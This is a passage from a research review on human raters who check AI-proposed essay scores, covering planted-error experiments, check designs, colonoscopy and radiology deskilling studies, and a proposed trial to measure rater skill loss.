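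The studies also differ on which errors are easier to correct. The Greek teachers came closer to the fair mark when the proposed mark was too harsh. The Taiwanese experts caught 51% of the generous errors and 40% of the harsh ones, although there were only nine generous errors. The Michigan assistants said they preferred an AI that was too strict. If it wrongly marked a requirement as missing, they went back to the essay and found it, but if it wrongly marked a requirement as met, they might never look.

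These tasks differ too much to show whether raters catch harsh or lenient errors more often. Giving a student 2 out of 10 is unpleasant, but no student is upset by a low score for a video's visual design. A programme should therefore measure its raters' catch rates for harsh and lenient errors separately.

### Two registered trials

Two larger experiments with teachers could fill some of these gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a plan to recruit 1,500 teachers. Some would mark short pieces of student work without AI, some with an AI's suggested grade, and others with the suggested grade and a brief explanation. The researchers would also vary whether the suggested grade was accurate.

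Unlike the first Greek experiment, this design includes both accurate AI suggestions and marks that teachers give without AI. The marks given without AI would provide a baseline for estimating how far a wrong suggestion shifts teachers' marks. The accurate suggestions would show how often teachers replace a good mark with a worse one. The trial was due to end in January 2026, and its registry entry listed no results in March.

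*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and the rest an assistant designed to give either fair or systematically harsh guidance. The harsh guidance is similar to a planted error, but teachers would have to judge the script without a checklist. The researchers would also randomly vary the student's name to test whether AI guidance reduces or increases name-based bias. Data collection was due to run until July 2026, and the registry entry had no results in April.

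### What these experiments leave open about skill

None of these studies shows that working with an AI made anyone worse at scoring. The Greek teachers could have counted the correct answers whether or not they had ever used AI, and they became more deferential within a few minutes. Both registered trials, too, would measure teachers' marks on a single occasion.

The EduPanel study comes closer to a test of skill, because its first round measured the experts' unaided accuracy. To detect a change in that accuracy, the researchers would have needed another blind round on new videos after the experts had worked with the AI. Even then, lower accuracy might have meant only that the experts were tired or still influenced by the AI scores they had just seen. A test for deskilling would have to follow months of AI use and include a comparison group that had kept scoring without AI.

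The Michigan trial ran for a whole semester, and some of its assistants used the AI for the first assignment and then worked without it on the second. Several wanted to keep writing comments in the AI's style, with questions that guide the student, but could not do so regularly under time pressure. This group's comments were of lower quality than those of the assistants who had the AI at the time. That comparison shows what the AI added while it was available. Lu and colleagues would have needed a sample of each assistant's unaided work from before the course to find out whether using the AI had changed how the assistants worked without it.

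## Experiments on how the check is designed

The EduPanel experts were told to verify the AI's scores but still let more than half of the planted errors pass. An exam board can try to improve checking by changing the task, for example by making raters commit to a score before they see the AI's. Researchers have tested this and other changes, but mostly with online workers and medical staff, so the results apply to examiners only by analogy.

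### The effort of correcting an error

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 online workers to test predictions they had taken from survey coding. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. The task was annotation rather than grading, since every item had one right answer.

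Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections. They missed more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

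The accuracy figures do not show that the extra work did harm, although Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors in their summary. The extra work seems to have made workers less ready to object. Accuracy covered only the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones. Given that mix, the two-point rise in accuracy means that the false correction rate fell by more than the catch rate did. If the catch rate fell by 5 percentage points, for instance, the false correction rate must have fallen by about 11.

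That trade-off would benefit a programme whose AI scores are mostly right, but only if its raters would otherwise change many correct scores. The workers in this experiment made many such false corrections, partly because nearly four in five of them wrongly changed one correct figure from a BlackBerry report. If raters seldom change correct scores, extra work would mostly reduce the number of errors they catch.

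Detection depended far more on the type of error than on the design of the form. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure.

Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who flags it. In essay scoring, the second group could score the flagged essays blind, which would also give the programme some unaided scores.

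Another option is to make accepting a score take as much work as changing it. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which some students had to write a brief reason for every AI writing suggestion they accepted or rejected. If raters had to do the same for every score, and each reason took 20 seconds to write, this would add more than five and a half hours per 1,000 essays. Requiring reasons only for changed scores would add about 33 minutes if raters changed one score in ten.

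### First impressions, attitudes and pay

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how workers treated the other seven, so early errors did not make them more watchful. But the task was short, and a rater who works with the same AI for months has far more time to form an opinion of it.

Workers' general attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

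This is weak evidence for choosing sceptical raters. More than half of the seven figures were wrong, so anyone who objected often tended to do better. If only 8% of AI scores were wrong, objecting often could easily make a rater less accurate. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

Offering money had no consistent effect. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offered some radiologists a $120 bonus, with a chance of winning that rose with their accuracy, and this made no significant difference either.

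Financial incentives worked better in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where they made participants more likely to override the AI's advice and improved their accuracy. They did much less to restore participants' willingness to admit doubt. In one of the studies, participants without AI advice said they did not know 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those with it. With money at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. If raters behave the same way, they will refer fewer difficult essays to a senior colleague when they can see an AI score. A programme could check this by comparing referral rates with and without the AI.

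### Scoring before or after the AI score appears

Fogliato and colleagues had already studied the order of judgements in clinical imaging with AI in *Who Goes First?* (2022). A year earlier, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", or designing software to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Requiring an initial decision is one way to do this, and Jain and colleagues cite the 2021 study as evidence that it can reduce over-reliance.

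In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested when to show AI suggestions to eight professional sleep scorers. The scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked without AI, with its suggestions visible from the start, or with suggestions shown only for a review after they had finished.

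The scorers came closer to the clinical standard with AI than without it. They counted arousals more accurately when they reviewed the AI's suggestions afterwards than when they saw them from the start, but reviewing afterwards took longer, and most preferred help from the start. The researchers had trained the AI on the same standard, though, so a scorer who simply copied its suggestions could also have appeared to improve.

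Making an initial judgement protects people from bad advice mainly by making them reluctant to change their answers, even when the advice is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right.

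Confidence seems to be part of the reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and rated their confidence on a five-point scale before they saw the AI's answer. When their answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was right. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that scoring before seeing the AI's score will do little to help a rater who is confident and wrong.

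All of these people had to keep an answer or abandon it, whereas a rater can choose a score between their own and the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In a regression predicting their final figure, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether or not this improved their estimate, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

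With similar weights, the examiner who gave the Estonian essay 14 and then saw the AI's 17 would revise the score to a little over 15. So scoring first does not prevent anchoring, but a programme that has stored the 14 could combine it with the AI's score by a fixed rule instead of asking the examiner to revise it.

### Keeping the two judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose a form of separate scoring for yes-or-no decisions. One person and the AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers worked out how this rule would have performed by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI.

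The rule gave the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often than people who had received AI advice. It was about 10 points more accurate where the AI was right and 12 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, separate judgements would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. Across these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

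The rule's weakness is that people and the AI often struggle with the same cases. When the AI was wrong, the rule did 17 points worse than a single person working alone. The tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, and they never saw the case if the first person had made the same mistake as the AI.

Separate judgements also need more human work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At those rates, 1,000 essays would need 1,220 to 1,490 readings. The real number would depend on how large a difference between scores the programme tolerates, because essay scores rarely match exactly on a long scale.

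Berger and colleagues recommend using the most skilled people as tiebreakers, because only a minority of cases reach them. This seems to conflict with Lyberg, who wanted the more accurate census coders to code and the less accurate ones to check. However, Lyberg's verifiers could see the first coder's answer, which limited how much their own skill could contribute, while a tiebreaker who judges blind can use all of her skill.

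### Explanations, evidence and verdicts

Software can show the AI's reasons along with its score in the hope that a rater will spot a bad argument, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection, which required people to do something with the explanation, reduced over-reliance and improved decisions about diabetes. When Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers reviewed their finished work, a version of the AI that displayed its reasons improved their detection of individual arousals by about 30% compared with one that did not. But in one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

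Jain and colleagues studied the AI's reasons separately from the evidence behind them. In their fact-checking task, an AI assistant had searched the web for evidence on each sentence. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave each group either a different part of the assistant's output or no help. The main results come from the 280 low-confidence sentences.

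Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters shown only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences where the verdict was right. But where the verdict was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor harmed their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored both.

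Giving evidence to the raters who handled low-confidence sentences raised the accuracy of the whole routing system from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study and many of the later raters could have taken part before. Unaided raters were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first round and 82.7% in the final round, by which point raters with evidence were no longer detectably more accurate than unaided raters.

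An essay-scoring system could imitate the evidence-only version by highlighting the passages relevant to each criterion without proposing a mark. The rater would still choose the mark, so she would keep practising that skill. She could be misled by what the software failed to highlight, however. The system might also save little time, since raters who had only the evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, almost the same as the average across the ten groups.

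### Whether to help the rater or hand over the case

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether people should see the AI's prediction at all. They recruited 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that chest X-rays showed particular abnormalities, with and without predictions from an image classifier. Judged against the average assessment of five experienced chest specialists, the classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

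Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. It also slowed them by about 4%. The predictions helped when they showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

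To find out what went wrong, the researchers had some radiologists read the same patients with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember the earlier reading. They then fitted this model:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. A person who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own view would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view, so they gave the AI too little weight.

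They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow might put the probability of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction, considered by itself, would multiply those odds by four. She should move to 50% if the prediction rests on entirely new information, but stay at 20% if it rests on the shadow she has already considered. With the estimated weights she moves to about 30%, too low in the first case and too high in the second.

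A rater could make the same mistake with an essay. If fluent prose has impressed both her and the AI, she learns little new from the AI's high score, but it may feel like a second opinion.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated that the AI should decide the X-ray cases where it is confident and that radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. For one type of abnormality, radiologists would read 51% of cases if missing a disease was harmful enough. The most accurate division of cases would also save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs, compared with having an unaided radiologist read every X-ray.

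Nobody has tried this division with the radiologists in the experiment, who might read differently if they knew they were receiving only uncertain cases. The classifier also gave probabilities without reasons, and the researchers leave open whether their result holds for generative AI. If people learned to combine the two sources of information correctly, showing them the AI's prediction would be best in many more cases.

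AI advice improved people's accuracy overall in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Subtracting their published differences gives a gain of about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and a loss of about 5.3 where it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the net gain was about 3 points. Weak, average and strong performers all did better with advice than alone.

The two studies are compatible, because AI advice can improve on unaided human judgement and still work less well than keeping the human and AI judgements separate. For an exam board, the more useful lesson from the radiologist study is that an average can hide a group of cases where advice does harm. If raters also do worse when they see the AI's uncertain scores, the software could withhold those scores and keep showing the others.

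### Warnings, training and accountability

Warnings alone seem to offer limited protection. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's summaries and evidence could mislead them, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. Every group with AI help received warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings reduced overreliance.

Agarwal and colleagues went further and trained their radiologists to use the AI. The radiologists learned how it worked and how accurate it was, studied 50 example patients with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. They still combined its predictions badly with their own judgement. Again, the study had no untrained group for comparison.

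Raters may benefit more from learning about their own accuracy than from learning about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Martin (2026) in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI assistance. An exam board could sensibly trial this kind of feedback by comparing raters' blind scores with reference scores and telling them where they tend to go wrong. The radiologists' results are only a correlation, so they do not show that such feedback would work.

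Accountability can also backfire if people feel accountable for the wrong thing. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on workers' concern for their image. An HR evaluator could see how much some workers relied on AI recommendations but not how much others did. A worker who fears looking dispensable has a reason to reject good advice. Similarly, raters who know that managers watch their override rates could start changing correct scores to look diligent. Holding them accountable for accuracy on essays with reference scores would avoid this incentive.

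| Design choice | Evidence | Setting | Cost in rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the right answer when rejecting the AI's | Fewer catches and fewer false corrections; accuracy 68% against 66%, with no difference after adjustment (Beck and colleagues) | 2,784 online workers extracting emissions figures | Extra work on each rejected answer |
| Pay for accuracy | No clear effect in two experiments (Beck and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues); more overriding and better accuracy in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | Online workers, radiologists and experimental participants | No direct cost |
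| Show AI suggestions only after the person has finished | More accurate counts than with help from the start (Kraft and colleagues) | Eight professional sleep scorers | Longer than help from the start |
| Keep judgements separate and use a tiebreaker | 4.45 points more accurate than AI advice, but about 12 points worse where the AI was wrong (Berger and colleagues) | Ten reanalysed datasets of yes-or-no decisions | A second reading in 22% to 49% of cases |
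| Show evidence without a verdict | 73.3% accuracy against 69.3% unaided; no detectable benefit after practice (Jain and colleagues) | Online workers checking facts in AI answers | About four minutes a sentence, similar to other kinds of help |
| Show the AI's prediction with every case | No average gain; harm where the AI was unsure (Agarwal and colleagues) | 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays | About 4% more |
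| Give each case to the AI or to a person | More accurate than unaided radiologists, by calculation only (Agarwal and colleagues) | The same radiologists' readings, for one abnormality | About half the cost of reading every case |

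## Studies of skill measured after the AI is taken away

Even if an exam board adopts the most accurate of these designs, its raters could be worse at scoring without the AI a year later. No published study appears to have tested for this by having examiners, essay raters or annotators score blind before and after months of AI-assisted work.

Among studies of annotators, the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to measuring skill after the AI is taken away. Raters working without AI were more accurate in the last round than in the first, although many of them may have had AI help in between. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison does not track individual raters, and nobody in the study worked with the AI for a whole season.

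Researchers in other fields have measured people's skill after taking the AI away. Some studied whether experienced doctors lose a skill, and others studied whether learners fail to acquire one.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

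The clinics started using the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

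The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so the study concerns the possible loss of an established skill.

The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The rate fell at all four clinics.

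Other measures changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas doctors found per examination fell from 0.54 before the AI was introduced to 0.43 after, but this difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a large rise or fall.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so something else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. For example, if the rate at similar clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, only about two points of the fall at the Polish clinics would be left to explain.

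Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra examinations replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen as much. They may still have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

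More of the patients were also men in the second period (45% against 38%), and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The patients in that period were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

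On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would tend to lower detection with or without the AI. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors searched less carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

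The researchers accept that chance may also have contributed. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 points. Clinics that have just had an unusually good three months tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) says findings from before-and-after comparisons like this one can only generate hypotheses.

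In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as skill reallocation. By this they mean that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding how to treat a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

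Reallocation could be worthwhile for a teacher who spends less time on marks and more on comments. It is less worthwhile for an examiner whose main job is to catch wrong AI scores, because she needs scoring skill whenever the AI makes a mistake.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for carefully controlled trials. They also agree with another letter that the loss could be larger for a type of growth not counted in their detection rate, because that type takes more mental effort to find. If that is right, a board should look for lost skill first in the hardest criteria, such as quality of argument.

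### Practice or effort

Lack of practice is a weak explanation for the Polish result. The doctors did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. They probably lost some further practice when screening stopped, but they still did the full task on many of their working days.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors may still have been able to find the adenomas but made less effort to look for them.

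The difference matters to an exam board that plans to protect its raters' skill by having them score some essays without seeing an AI score. This would keep them in practice, but they might make less effort if they come to treat a missing AI score as a reason to expect less of themselves. Still, a lapse of attention may do less damage in scoring than in colonoscopy, because the whole essay stays available and a rater can go back to a paragraph she skimmed.

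### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The Polish doctors still used AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when AI was removed completely. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They carried out 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

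| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), adjusted for clustering by doctor |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), adjusted for clustering by doctor |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but after it was taken away, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors became neither better nor worse at working alone.

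The result is only limited evidence that experienced doctors keep their skill. The lower end of their interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study cannot rule out a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish estimate. The AI also made no detectable difference to these doctors while it was on. They may have taken little notice of it, in which case they would have had little reason to lose skill by using it.

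Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill in the less experienced doctors. They kept gaining experience between their first-phase and final-phase examinations, which were about 17 months apart on average. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the fall in the Polish study was temporary and disappears after people stop using AI. A temporary fall would not be deskilling by the definition used here, but it would still matter to an exam board, because raters who check AI scores all year would have no break in which to recover their skill. The two studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, where a loss of vigilance might show first.

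A Japanese study complicates this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors worked both with and without the AI throughout, as they did in Poland, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports a sample of 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations.

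Doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The patients in rooms with and without AI may also have differed, even though the researchers had matched them on recorded characteristics. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between patients. They also think some doctors may have learned from the AI and carried the skill into their unaided work, but they acknowledge that their design cannot easily separate this learning from the direct effects of AI.

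One of the three studies found a fall, but its design does not rule out several other explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese studies weaken the case that AI routinely makes experienced doctors worse, but they were not precise or controlled enough to show that it does no harm.

### Learning a task with AI help

The randomised evidence mostly concerns learners. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines the quantity that matters as:

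change in skill = unaided ability after using AI − unaided ability before

The definition leaves out performance with the AI, because that can rise even when skill stays the same or falls. Fan's review also separates people who already have a skill from those still forming it. The same person can be in both groups, as when an expert programmer learns an unfamiliar tool.

In a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, as reported by Fan, professional software engineers learned a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI assistance. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The AI users were not significantly faster at the task.

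Screen recordings suggested that engineers who engaged with the AI's answers learned more than those who handed it the work. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who engaged with its answers may have been keener learners from the start.

Similar experiments with students have had mixed results. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school mathematics students either no AI, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot or a version designed to give hints instead of solutions. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with the hint version did even better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than the control group's.

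Across trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked the AI for solutions. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite result. In their supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Most of the gain came from participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once the assistant was taken away.

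Fan concludes that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, depending on the kind of help or how people use it. Fan does not conclude that doing the thinking yourself is what protects learning. In some experiments, researchers randomly assigned the type of AI help, but in none did they randomly assign how much thinking people did.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Participants asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was taken away, and their scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. Participants who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, after the researchers controlled for initial ability.

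This is still weaker evidence than a comparison of people assigned to cheap or expensive help. The researchers controlled the cost, but participants decided whether to ask, and those who were struggling to learn may have asked more. The overestimate is perhaps the most useful finding for an exam board, because it implies that the board shouldn't use a rater's accuracy with AI scores on the screen as a measure of her accuracy without them.

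### How much of this applies to raters?

The results for learners are most relevant to new examiners. An AI score is closer to a solution than to a hint, because it gives the rater the number she is supposed to work out. Software that only highlights relevant passages is closer to the hint version of the mathematics chatbot. If rating works like mathematics practice, new examiners who always see the AI score first may take longer to learn to use the rubric.

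Experienced examiners could also be affected when they meet a new question or rubric. A history examiner with 20 years' experience still has to learn what a borderline answer looks like for this summer's question. If she sees AI scores from the first day, she may check them competently from general experience without learning that standard herself.

The effect may be smaller in scoring than in programming or mathematics, because examiners usually start with training and annotated examples, while the participants in many of these experiments were learning mainly from the task itself. Examiners also have to read an essay to check its score properly, so some of the learning would still take place. But most of the experiments lasted hours or days, and an examiner could work with AI for years.

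AI use can look harmless in a group selected for skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who had reached one of these competitions, a shift towards that style was associated with better performance without AI. The study suggests that qualifying had filtered out people who used AI as a substitute for practice.

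The data are observational, but a board could easily make the same mistake if it requires raters to pass a blind test each year and then studies only those who pass. It will conclude that AI has done little harm, because the raters whose skill declined most have already left the sample.

### AI as a trainer of raters

AI could also make people better raters. Wu, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking*, had graduate students judge research papers on rigour, originality, significance and academic conventions. They compared student marks, two kinds of AI marks and marks students gave with AI support against expert judgements of 121 papers. With AI support, the average distance from the experts' marks fell from 3.260 to 1.221, and the marks became more consistent.

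That is a large gain, but the students had the AI's help when they gave these marks, so an accurate AI could have produced much of the gain even if the students learned nothing. To show that their own judgement had improved, the students would need to mark new papers without help and do better than similar students who had practised without AI. The researchers say only that the changes they saw in how students worked may contribute to the students' ability to assess.

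Better evidence for AI as a trainer comes from a task other than scoring. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. These roles are reversed in verification, where the person comments on the AI's attempt.

An exam board could train raters in the same way. Each rater would commit to a score for an essay, then see the experts' consensus score and an AI's explanation of how the essay's features fit the rubric. Programmes already do something similar with annotated samples, but this method could give each rater feedback on her own mistakes. Vaishya and Vaish recommend the same order for trainee surgeons, who would form their own view first and then have to say what the AI had added and where it might be wrong.

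Feedback to raters should be based on the experts' score wherever one exists. If it were based on the AI's score, raters could learn to bunch marks in the middle as the AI does. A board could check for this by having raters mark very strong and very weak essays without seeing any other score.

### A trial that would settle the matter

An exam board could answer the main question with a randomised trial lasting one scoring season. Half the raters would see the AI score before scoring each essay, and the other half would score without it. Both groups would have the same training, hourly targets and mix of essays. Before the season, at intervals during it and at the end, all raters would take a test without AI scores, using essays that have expert consensus scores.

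Suppose that raters who see AI scores match the reference on 80% of essays before the season and 74% afterwards, while the blind group goes from 80% to 79%. The effect of working with AI is then:

(74 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −5 percentage points

Without the blind group, the board would have had only a before-and-after comparison, as in the Polish study, and would have attributed all six points to the AI. The board should also use several sets of test essays and vary which raters get which set first, so that differences in difficulty between the sets don't distort the result.

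The trial would have to be fairly large. If a rater matches the reference on about 80% of essays, her result on a 100-essay test has a random error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such tests has an error of about 5.7. Raters will also genuinely change by different amounts. If that variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard deviation of the measured changes is about 7.5. The number of raters needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the usual 5% significance level, is:

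n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7.5² / effect²

By this calculation, the board would need about 36 raters in each group to detect an effect of 5 points, and about 98 to detect an effect of 3 points. If each rater scored 20 essays instead of 100, it would need about 116 in each group to detect the 5-point effect. If the board wanted a reliable answer for new and experienced raters separately, it would need these numbers for each.

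To find out whether a loss lasts, the board should withdraw the AI after the season, have everyone score blind for two months, give them the same refresher course and test them again. If the gap between the groups has closed, the fall was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect it was in Poland. If the gap remains, the loss of skill is lasting.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI, one after the other. This design suits temporary effects but is risky for studying deskilling, because raters who had lost skill while working with AI would carry the loss into their period without it and make the two conditions look more alike. Assigning each rater to only one condition avoids this problem.

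The board should also check whether raters use the AI scores, since the experienced Norwegian doctors may have ignored their software. Changes to scores and time spent on each essay would help to show this. The board should also test raters who leave during the season, if they agree, so that the results do not cover only those who stay.

People may try harder on a formal test than they do at work, so the trial could miss the loss of effort that Budzyń and colleagues suspect. To detect it, the board could include some essays without AI scores in the ordinary queue and compare raters' accuracy on them with their test results. Raters who do well on the test but badly on these essays still have the skill but are not using it.

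One season may be too short for raters who have scored for decades to lose skill. The board could keep the two groups going for a second year, but it would have to go without the savings from AI on half its raters' work for that long.

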